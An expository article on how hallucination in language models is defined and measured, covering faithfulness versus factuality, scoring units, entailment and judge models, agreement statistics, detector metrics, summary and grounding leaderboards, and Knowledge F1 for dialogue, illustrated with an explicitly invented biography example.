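# Measuring hallucination in language models: factuality, faithfulness, support and unit of scoring, and what each metric can show

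## What a hallucination metric compares, and how a score is built

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. The result is usually fluent, whether or not it is correct. Researchers call part of the text a hallucination when it is false or when the evidence that should support it does not. The term comes from psychology, where it means a perception without an external stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that the term was borrowed because hallucinated text also seems to be based on something real.

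A hallucination metric quantifies such text, for example as the percentage of statements in a biography that Wikipedia supports. Researchers use these numbers to compare models and to argue that a new method helps. The definition above covers both false and unsupported text, but a sentence can have either fault without the other, and many studies measure only one.

The *reference* is whatever a study checks the text against: a document the model received, a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, a human's answer, or other answers the same model gave to the same question. A claim has *support* if a named piece of evidence backs it. *Faithfulness* is narrower, since a claim is faithful only if it follows from the input the model received, whether or not the claim is true. *Factuality* means that a claim is true of the world. Researchers can't check a claim against the world directly, so they judge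 factuality from a knowledge source they trust, and what they record is often support by that source. A claim that lacks support may still be true. The *unit of scoring* is the piece of text that gets one label. It can be a word, a marked span of words, an atomic fact (a short statement that carries one piece of information), a sentence or the whole response.

### Four claims about Ada Moreau

In an invented example, a source text states that the chemist Ada Moreau was born in Lyon, studied in Geneva and won the Keller Prize in 1989. In fact, she won the prize in 1988. She also taught in Oslo, which the source omits, and never studied in Vienna. A model is given the source and writes: "Moreau was born in Lyon and won the Keller Prize in 1989. She taught in Oslo and studied in Vienna."

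| Claim | Does it follow from the source? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Lyon | Yes | Yes |
| Won the Keller Prize in 1989 | Yes | No |
| Taught in Oslo | No | Yes |
| Studied in Vienna | No | No |

Two of the four claims are faithful and two are true, so a faithfulness metric and a factuality metric both give 50%. The percentages alone don't show that the metrics disagree about two of the claims, the one about the prize and the one about Oslo. An editor who wants summaries that add nothing to the source would object to the claim about Oslo, while a reader who wants to know when Moreau won her prize would object to the wrong date.

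### How studies have used the word

Which of the four claims is a hallucination depends on whom one asks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. In their usage a summary is hallucinated if it contains a span of words that the input document does not support, so they would mark Oslo and Vienna. Truth is no defence. One of their summaries correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article had not given the year, and "2016" counted as a hallucination. (They were relaxed about such cases, and argued that additions are acceptable if they are factual and make for a better summary.)

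A year later, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) cited that paper for the "hallucination" problem and described the problem as plausible statements that are factually incorrect. This is the other sense of the word, in which the prize date and Vienna count as hallucinations. The paper's opening example is a biography of the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho written by OpenAI's model GPT-3, in which Cho himself identified the false statements.

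*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a knowledge source that users consider reliable supports each claim, rather than judging claims against a single global truth. It uses Wikipedia for biographies, so the verdict on Moreau depends on what Wikipedia contains about her.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking truth out of the definition and reserving "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination under this definition, because it matches the training data. The distinction is useful for finding the cause of an error. Hallucination in this sense is harder to measure, because outsiders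 can seldom inspect a model's training data. *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, treat all of these as one definition with different settings. An evaluator fixes a "reference world", a rule for which source wins when sources conflict, and a function that labels each claim true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false in that world. Their example is a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes, being fictional, has no real address. That answer may count as a hallucination to someone who works on summaries but not to someone who works on general questions. The framework makes the choice of reference explicit, but it does not fully unify the definitions. The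 claim about Moreau's post in Oslo is unknown, because her source neither supports nor contradicts it. Maynez and colleagues count such a claim as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues do not. The framework reproduces the older rule only if one assumes that the source is complete, so that whatever it omits counts as false. The worked example on summaries makes that assumption.

Current surveys mostly count both senses as hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence, and describe a division into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same division. But these surveys use "faithfulness" to cover more than agreement with a source. Alansari and Luqman's examples include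 a model that ignores a request to translate into Arabic, and one that gives 50 as the value of 5+5×5. Neither is a claim that goes beyond a source. Other papers depart further from the source-based meaning. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), faithfulness means accuracy on all questions for which the model had enough information. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, a faithfulness hallucination is an answer that misinterprets the question. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study labelled its data.

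### From a generation to a published number

To measure hallucination, an evaluator must choose which reference to use, which unit to score, how to label each unit, how to add up the labels and what to conclude from the score.

The reference can be incomplete, and it can be wrong. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, examined the first problem in question answering, where the reference is often a human answer of a few words. They write the two competing rules as follows, for an answer *a* and a set of reference answers *R*:

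- Faithfulness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that *R* does not support.
- Factual correctness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that *R* contradicts, or one specific, checkable claim that is false.

If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, the capital of France", the first rule flags the answer and the second does not. Both rules flag "Paris, founded in 1887". Their discussion focuses on true additions, like Moreau's post in Oslo. The prize date shows that the rules can also disagree when the reference contains an error, because an answer that repeats the error passes the first rule and fails the second. Human checking may not help here. Annotators in the study looked at the reference first and searched elsewhere only if it did not settle the question, so they would probably miss a wrong date stated clearly in the reference.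 The study may include such errors, since one of its three question sets is TruthfulQA, in which Bang and colleagues report incorrect reference answers.

Comparing an answer with the model's other answers avoids the need for an outside source, but agreement between them shows only that the model is consistent. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates persistent falsehoods, such as myths learned from training data, from errors that are closer to random. A consistency check is unlikely to catch the persistent kind.

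The next choice is the unit of scoring. A large unit can mix supported and unsupported facts, as Min and colleagues found in 40% of the ChatGPT sentences in their data. Smaller units avoid this, but someone has to divide the text, and the division sets the denominator of the score (for Moreau, four if one counts claims and two if one counts sentences). Dividing the text can also change its meaning. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is likely true" must not become "X is true", which would turn a cautious statement into a false one. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored the same prediction of where an error lies against labels for characters, words, entities and sentences, each with its usual metric, and got results from 0.27 to 1.00.

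A person or a model must then label each unit. Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many studies use an entailment model. One text *entails* another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is true, and an entailment model is a classifier that sorts pairs of texts into entailed, neutral and contradictory. With the Moreau source as the first text, "born in Lyon" is entailed and "taught in Oslo" is neutral. Whether "studied in Vienna" contradicts the source is a matter of judgement, since a person can study in two cities. Researchers would call it an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source and an extrinsic one if it adds to it. An entailment model cannot tell a true addition from a false one, because its only input is the two texts. Valjakka and colleagues ran such a model on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. It made 474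 errors, and 468 of them were false alarms.

The alternative is a *judge model*, a language model that receives the text, usually with a reference and a definition of hallucination, and returns a label. Judges are more flexible, but their labels depend on the definition in the prompt. In the same study, the human annotator found hallucinations in 51% of the answers by one small model, Mistral-7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the same answers when the prompt defined hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and 59% when a second prompt explained that absence from the reference is not contradiction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 moved only from 54% to 52% between the two prompts, so judges also differ in how literally they apply a definition. In a control experiment with a third judge, GPT-5-mini, giving the first prompt the more elaborate structure of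 the second but keeping its definition brought no detectable improvement, which suggests that the definition caused the difference.

To find out whether labels are reliable, researchers have two annotators label the same items and compute *Cohen's kappa*. Raw agreement flatters, because two people who guess will often coincide. Kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

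A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers, or 90.3%. Chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa was 0.808, which counts as strong. If we treat the two columns of the Moreau table as two annotators, they agree on two of four claims. Chance agreement is also 50%, so kappa is 0. A high kappa does not prove that the annotators measured the right thing. For example, two annotators who both trust the source will agree that Moreau won her prize in 1989, even if the source is wrong.

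Studies usually combine the judgments on a long text's claims into *factual precision*, the share of those claims that the knowledge source supports. *Factual recall* is the share of the facts that should be in the text that it actually states. A model that wrote only "Moreau was born in Lyon" would have a precision of 100%. If a biography should mention her birthplace, studies, prize and teaching, the model's recall would be 25%. A model can therefore get high precision by saying little. Measuring recall requires someone to decide which facts should be included, which is perhaps why fewer studies report it.

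Evaluators must also choose how to average scores. Suppose a second biography has 36 supported claims out of 40. The mean of the two biographies' scores is 70%, but pooling all 44 claims gives 86%, because the longer text contributes most of the claims. Evaluators also have to decide how to treat an *abstention*, a response in which the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of the average. Valjakka and colleagues count "I am not sure" as an answer without a hallucination, so it lowers the hallucination rate.

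Liu and colleagues ask what a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" actually measures, and the Moreau text shows why the question matters. Deleting the words about Oslo raises faithfulness from two claims in four to two in three but lowers factuality from two in four to one in three, so whether the edit reduces hallucination depends on which is measured. Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of the input, output, available evidence and unit of scoring taken together, not of the model alone. They hold that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if these and the labelling rules are similar enough. That seems right, though it rules out many comparisons people would like to make.

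### Scores for detectors

Many studies test a detector instead of rating a model. A detector gives each unit a score for how suspect it is, and the studies measure how well these scores match the labels. Precision and recall have a different meaning here. A detector's precision is the share of the units it flags that are hallucinated, and its recall is the share of hallucinated units that it flags.

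Such results depend on the *base rate*, the share of units in the dataset that are hallucinated. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, it was 72.3% for answers to the multi-step questions in HotpotQA and 30.3% for answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA. A detector that flags everything is therefore right 72.3% of the time on HotpotQA and 30.3% on TriviaQA. A better detector, which catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of sound answers, would have a precision of about 91% on HotpotQA and 63% on TriviaQA.

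Flagging also requires a threshold, the score above which a unit counts as suspect. Two common summaries don't require choosing one. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated unit scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 50%, whatever the share of hallucinated units. For example, a detector might give Lyon a suspicion score of 0.1, Oslo 0.4, the prize date 0.6 and Vienna 0.9. If the labels record factuality, the two false claims, the prize date and Vienna, score above both true ones, so AUROC is 100%. If the labels record faithfulness, the hallucinations are Oslo and Vienna. Oslo scores below the faithful prize date, so one of the four pairings of a hallucinated claim with a faithful one is in the wrong order, and AUROC is 75%.

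*AUC-PR*, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises a detector's precision as the threshold falls and the detector catches more of the target class. The target class may be either the hallucinated units or the sound ones. When hallucinations are rare, AUC-PR shows more clearly than AUROC how many flags would be false alarms. Its chance level is the base rate of the target class, so a score can't be interpreted without that rate. With hallucinations as the target, an AUC-PR of 60% would be about twice the chance level on the TriviaQA answers and below chance on the HotpotQA ones.

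## Checking a summary or answer against its source

When a model summarises an article or answers a question about a contract, the obvious thing to check its output against is the document it received. Maynez and colleagues compared 2,500 summaries with their source articles by hand, and later studies still use their categories and data.

### One-sentence summaries of BBC articles

The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news stories, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. The researchers drew 500 stories at random and took five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by different neural networks. PTGEN is a recurrent network that can copy words from the article, and TCONVS2S is a convolutional network. TRANS2S and BERTS2S are both Transformers, the design behind today's language models. TRANS2S was trained only on XSum, while BERTS2S started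 from BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of general text.

Three trained annotators read each article with its summary, marked every span that the article did not support, and labelled it as intrinsic or extrinsic. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article named him only as a likely candidate. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from elsewhere, such as the first name "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith. Maynez and colleagues classify a hallucination by where its material comes from, so "Nigel" is extrinsic even though it contradicts the article.

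The first three columns below give the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked. A summary can contain both kinds. The last column follows from the paper's detailed results.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Share of extrinsic cases judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 3% |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 7% |
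| TRANS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 5% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 10% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

The journalists did worse than two of the four systems. An XSum summary is the opening sentence of the story, which the dataset's creators separated from the rest, and it often contains facts that the rest does not repeat. The researchers assumed these sentences were true and did not check them. Systems trained on such examples also learn to add facts, but unlike the journalists, they have no reporting to draw on.

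To find out how many additions were true, annotators checked 1,869 hallucinated system summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google. The paper's main result is that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The figure works out at 94% across the four systems. But the annotators judged whole sentences, not the added words, and a sentence counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. For example, the summary that gives the correct election year, 2016, also names a nonexistent Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, so the whole sentence is false. This means that over 90% of the summaries with an addition failed the check, and the share of additions that were false may well be lower.

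The unanimity rule also affects the first result. The 1,869 summaries are 93% of the 2,000 that the systems wrote, but the "either kind" column averages only 77% for the systems. The gap is presumably made up of summaries in which at least one of the three annotators marked a word but they did not all mark the same one. Their agreement was still good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.67 to 0.73 for marking hallucinated words and 0.88 to 0.91 for judging truth.

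Few researchers have repeated the second check. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, about half of them on summaries. Most compared the output with its input, and only seven papers used outside knowledge. Twenty-seven reported no measure of agreement between annotators.

### Which automatic scores follow the human labels

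Maynez and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could replace marking by hand. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. BERTScore is similar, but also gives credit for words with related meanings. The entailment score is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the summary follows from the article. The table gives each score's Spearman rank correlation with the human labels, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

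| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |

ROUGE's poor performance makes sense because it compares a summary with the journalist's sentence, not the article. Three quarters of those sentences contain something the article does not support, so a system can raise its ROUGE score by reproducing unsupported claims.

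The question-answering score did worst. It uses one model to write questions from the summary and another to answer them from the article, and it treats matching answers as a sign of faithfulness. One garbled summary reported that a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The question generated from it was about the type of mine that had collapsed. The answer from the article, "coal", matched the summary, so the summary passed.

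Entailment had the highest correlation, but at 0.431 it was only moderate. The model also overestimated faithfulness, classing 41.8% of the BERTS2S summaries as entailed, whereas the annotators found 26.9% faithful. These problems may arise partly because the model was trained on pairs of single sentences but was used here to compare a sentence with a whole article.

### From an entailment model to a score

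A common remedy is to divide both texts before comparing them:

1. Split the source into passages and the output into claims.
2. For each claim *c* and passage *p*, use an entailment model to estimate e(*p*, *c*), the probability that *p* entails *c*.
3. Keep the score of the best passage: support(*c*) = max over *p* of e(*p*, *c*).
4. Combine the claims, for example by taking the share whose support exceeds 0.5, or by taking the lowest value if one unsupported claim should fail the whole text.

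Suppose the invented source on Ada Moreau has two sentences: "Ada Moreau, a chemist, was born in Lyon and studied in Geneva" and "She won the Keller Prize in 1989." An entailment model might give these scores:

| Claim | First sentence | Second sentence | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Lyon | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Won the Keller Prize in 1989 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Taught in Oslo | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
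| Studied in Vienna | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Two of the four claims exceed 0.5, so the text scores 50%. Under the stricter rule it scores 0.05 and fails.

Each step can introduce errors. Splitting the source separates "she" from the name it refers to, so a cautious model might give the claim about the prize a lower score. A claim such as "a winner of the Keller Prize studied in Geneva" would get a low score because it follows only from the two sentences together. Taking the maximum is less reliable in long documents, since every extra passage is another chance of a mistakenly high score. It also ignores contradictions. If a report gives a figure on page 2 and corrects it on page 40, a claim that repeats the old figure is still supported by the passage on page 2.

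Comparing every claim with every passage takes a lot of computation, so some systems first search for the most relevant passage and check the claim only against that. Another approach is to train a better checker. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a model with 770 million parameters, trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote to include realistic errors. The model learned from them to verify each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools existing datasets of human labels, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost, which makes it practical to check every sentence a system produces.

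### Attribution and citations

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) gives human annotators a more exact standard, called attribution to identified sources. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, …" followed by the statement. Annotators first check that they can understand the statement in context, including whom a pronoun refers to, and then check whether the source supports all of it. They do not check whether the statement is true, so "Moreau won the Keller Prize in 1989" is attributable to a source that gives that year, even though she won it in 1988.

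The standard becomes harder to apply when an answer draws on several documents, because the reader has to know which document backs which claim. Search-based systems such as PerplexityAI therefore attach citations, and evaluators score them in two ways. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that have a citation, or a set of citations, that backs them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that back the claim they are attached to. (These are different quantities from factual precision and recall, and from the precision and recall of a detector.)

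Suppose the Moreau text cites its source after the claims about Lyon and the prize, but not after those about Oslo and Vienna. Citation recall is two in four, or 50%, and citation precision is two in two, or 100%. If the model instead cites the source after all four claims, recall stays at 50% but precision falls to 50%. The second version is worse for the reader because two unsupported claims now look documented. Only precision reflects this difference, and neither measure detects the wrong prize date.

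### Leaderboards for long documents

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, applies the source-based standard to long answers. It has 1,719 prompts, about half of which are private (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one prompt, the user supplies a text about robots that clean skyscraper windows and asks how they work and what will happen to the people who do the job now.

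Several judge models then label each response as a whole. A response is accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A vague answer could easily pass this test, so the judges also decide whether the response addresses the request. If a user asks why revenue fell and the model answers only that the company faced challenges, the answer counts as inaccurate. A model's score is its percentage of accurate responses, averaged over the judges.

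The first version of FACTS Grounding used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led the initial ranking with 83.6%. The *FACTS Grounding* page on LLM Stats, which collects scores, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently under the same rules. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the prompts but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 74.2%. The two scores may be for slightly different versions of the model, but the new judging probably explains most of the drop.

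That was the highest score in the December table, which predates the 2026 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus with 62.1%. The margins of error are two to three points, so these scores don't reliably rank the middle three. Two of those three also served as the judges. Models tend to favour their own output, which is why the benchmark uses judges from two developers. But favouritism can't fully explain the scores, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got only 50.0%.

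The judges' own error rates matter more for reading these numbers. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 320 responses, of which people had judged about 252 to be grounded in the document and 68 not. The reported precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
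| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 69 | 72% |

A judge that labeled everything as grounded would have been correct 79% of the time, so Cheng and colleagues were right to choose their judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the grounded and ungrounded classes, and both judges scored about 65 out of 100 on it.

If these error rates held for every model, a model that never strayed from the document would score about 78%, and one that strayed in every response would score about 42%. The rates evidently vary, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini score below 42%, at 36.2% and 29.3%, though the rule against evasive answers also lowers scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers contain a hallucination. The benchmark is better evidence of large differences between models than of how often any one model hallucinates.

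Vectara, a company that sells search and answering software, runs a leaderboard for summaries only. It defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of articles whose summary scores below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, on HHEM, its own detection model. In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer, harder ones, ranging from news stories to a technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under 20% of the passage's length.

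Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the new set, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara describes the leaderboard as a comparison of factuality, but its procedure checks a summary against the passage, so the result is a faithfulness score. Vectara also sells HHEM, which doesn't make the figures wrong but is a reason to want a second judge. Its researchers have offered one themselves. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) cites the limits of current detectors and introduces FaithJudge, a judge model that receives examples of hallucinations labelled by people. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a system searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers.)

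Gemini 3 Pro has a 13.6% hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard and a 31% failure rate on FACTS Grounding. Both leaderboards label whole responses, but they use different tasks and judges, and they treat models that avoid the task differently. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports an answer rate beside it, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarize the hard articles. FACTS Grounding counts an evasive answer as a failure.

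### Judges that already know the answer

A faithfulness check should flag a true addition such as Moreau's post in Oslo. A judge model may miss it because the model may accept a claim it recognises as true from its own knowledge of the world. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* by adding a short description to a name in correct summaries of news articles. One summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. The first altered version adds that Belfast is a city of the United Kingdom, which is true but not in the article. The second adds that it is a city in America. The judge has to sort summaries into three classes: no hallucination, factual hallucination (a true addition) and non-factual hallucination (a false one).

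The 1,336 summaries fall into three classes of similar size. Methods are scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over the three classes. Random guessing scored 0.32, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 0.46. The best method scored 0.50. In it, GPT-4o first looked for evidence in the article, then searched a knowledge base for whatever was missing. The 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 did no better than the 32-billion-parameter version.

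Qi and colleagues then examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors on true additions, from runs in which the model reasoned step by step. In 19, it answered "no hallucination", either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the article contained the added fact. In nine, it called the true addition false for lack of evidence. The remaining two were reasoning errors, such as identifying the unsupported words and then calling the summary faithful.

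These models are old, and the additions are artificial, always a descriptive phrase after a name. A newer judge might do much better. The errors are still worrying, because if a judge accepts unsupported additions because they match facts in its training data, its faithfulness score partly measures truth. A model that adds accurate facts missing from the source will then look more faithful than it is. Human annotators can make the same mistake, though they are less likely to know obscure facts.

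### Errors in the source, and copying

A model's statements can be unreliable even when its faithfulness score is high, because it may have repeated errors from its source, such as Moreau's prize date. It is hard to say how often this happens, because neither of the studies that labelled both faithfulness and truth looked for it. Maynez and colleagues checked the truth of only the hallucinated summaries and counted all faithful ones as factual. Qi and colleagues assumed that their news articles were correct and did not consider statements that were faithful but false. That assumption is reasonable for BBC stories but much less so for customer reviews, which FACTS Grounding includes among its documents.

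A good faithfulness score also doesn't show that a model can answer factual questions well without a source. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on FACTS Grounding but only 30.7% on a companion test of factual questions with no document provided. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower on FACTS Grounding (69.0%) but far higher on the companion test (76.4%).

A system can also score well by copying, without giving people what they want. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system that returned that sentence would always be perfectly faithful. *FEQA* (2020) reports that real systems that copy sentences from the document are largely faithful, and that errors become more frequent as systems use more of their own wording. Vectara's limit on length prevents a model from returning the whole article, but a model could still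 copy a few sentences. The request filter in FACTS Grounding is a better safeguard, because a copied opening would seldom answer the user's question.

Maynez and colleagues recommend pairing entailment with a score such as ROUGE that compares the output with a human summary. They also tried using entailment to choose between summaries, picking the one with the highest entailment score from the four systems' summaries of each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9%, for BERTS2S alone, to 31.5%, and the share that were faithful or true rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Entailment was useful here for choosing among summaries from systems that had not been trained to maximize it. It would be less useful as a training target, since a system could learn to score well by copying from the article.

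### When the document should win

There is still a good case for faithfulness, because a user who supplies a document usually wants to know what it contains. Jacovi and colleagues require the model to leave out its own knowledge even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. One of their prompts supplies a text about court rulings on medical marijuana and asks what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded. The right answer is the conclusion that the text reports. If a model summarised a draft biography of Moreau and silently changed 1989 to 1988, the summary would be more accurate, but the editor would not learn that the draft contains a mistake. The case is stronger for private contracts and unpublished results, which may have no outside source to check them against. The user can also verify a faithful answer by reading the document, but cannot see where an addition from the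 model's memory came from.

Maynez and colleagues took the more permissive view that true additions can improve a summary. They are probably right for sports readers who want some background. The disagreement is about who is responsible for the content. Someone who supplies a document has chosen to rely on it, or at least wants to examine it. But if a person asks a search-based assistant when Moreau won her prize, the system picks the page. If the page is wrong, a faithful answer misleads that person just as an invented one would.

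## Word overlap with reference knowledge in dialogue

People often ask a chatbot questions without supplying a document, so it has to rely on what it learned in training or find a source itself. Shuster and colleagues tested whether a chatbot makes fewer false statements when it searches Wikipedia before each reply. People rated a sample of the replies, and the researchers also proposed a quick automatic score, Knowledge F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and a reference passage. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still includes Knowledge F1 among the hallucination metrics it compares.

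### Searching before each reply

The conversations come from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of 22,311 chats between pairs of crowdworkers on 1,365 topics. One member of each pair, the "wizard", could consult Wikipedia, and the dataset records which sentence the wizard used for each reply.

The baseline was BART-Large, a language model with about 400 million parameters, which wrote each reply from the conversation alone. The retrieval systems used the same model but added a search:

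1. A second network, the retriever, converts each of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words into a list of numbers.
2. It converts the conversation so far in the same way, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The passages with the highest totals, usually five, are the search results.
3. BART receives the conversation together with these passages and writes the reply.

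The systems differ in how BART combines the passages. If *x* is the conversation, *z* a passage and *y* a reply, the version called RAG-Sequence estimates the probability of a whole reply as a weighted average over the passages, with weights from the retriever:

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

RAG-Token takes this average separately for each word, so one reply can mix material from several passages. In FiD-RAG, BART uses all the passages at once as it generates the reply, without averaging.

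### How Knowledge F1 works

Knowledge F1 compares the model's reply with the wizard's passage. Its precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage, and its recall is the share of the passage's words that occur in the reply. F1 combines the two:

Knowledge F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words / (words in reply + words in passage)

Suppose the wizard's passage is a true 13-word sentence, "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in 1946 and studied chemistry in Geneva."

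| Reply | Words | Shared words | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Moreau was born in Lyon in 1946 | 8 | 7 | 67% |
| Yes, Moreau was born in Lyon in 1964 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Yes, Moreau was born in Lyon | 6 | 5 | 53% |
| She came from Lyon | 4 | 1 | 12% |

The false year lowers the score by about ten points, the same as a harmless change to any other matching word would. The drop is smaller in longer texts. With a reply of 20 words and a passage of 27, one wrong word lowers the score by about four points. The reply with the false year scores higher than the one that gives no year, because its second "in" is another match, and the last reply has the lowest score although it is true.

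Word order does not affect Knowledge F1 either. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, give an example from a Wizard of Wikipedia chatbot. The passage stated that French cuisine "was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine", and the chatbot replied that "italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine". The full reply has a Knowledge F1 of 86%, although it reverses the direction of influence.

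*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) objects that F1 rewards a reply for reproducing the passage, which makes little sense when a user has asked for one fact. It proposes K-Precision, which uses only the precision part of F1. On the Moreau replies, K-Precision is 88% for the right year, 75% for the wrong year and 83% for no year, so leaving out the year now scores higher than getting it wrong. The reversed sentence about cuisine still scores 90%.

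Shuster and colleagues used their own metric, Rare F1, to reduce the weight of common words. It leaves out the most frequent words, which together make up half of all word occurrences in the dataset's human messages, and computes F1 on the rest. But it compares the model's reply with the wizard's reply, not with the passage, so if the wizard did not mention Moreau's year of birth, replies giving 1946 and 1964 get the same score. However, researchers can compute Rare F1 for any set of human conversations, even without a record of what the speaker had read.

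### Automatic scores

The next table gives scores on the validation set for topics that also occur in the training data. The last two rows give the scores for the wizard's own reply and for a plain copy of the wizard's passage.

| Reply | F1 with the human reply | Knowledge F1 | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 21.0 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| BART with retrieval (RAG-Token, five passages) | 22.5 | 26.0 | 17.8 |
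| BART given the wizard's passage | 39.1 | 61.2 | 40.1 |
| The wizard's own reply | 100 | 35.9 | 100 |
| The copied passage | 35.9 | 100 | 39.5 |

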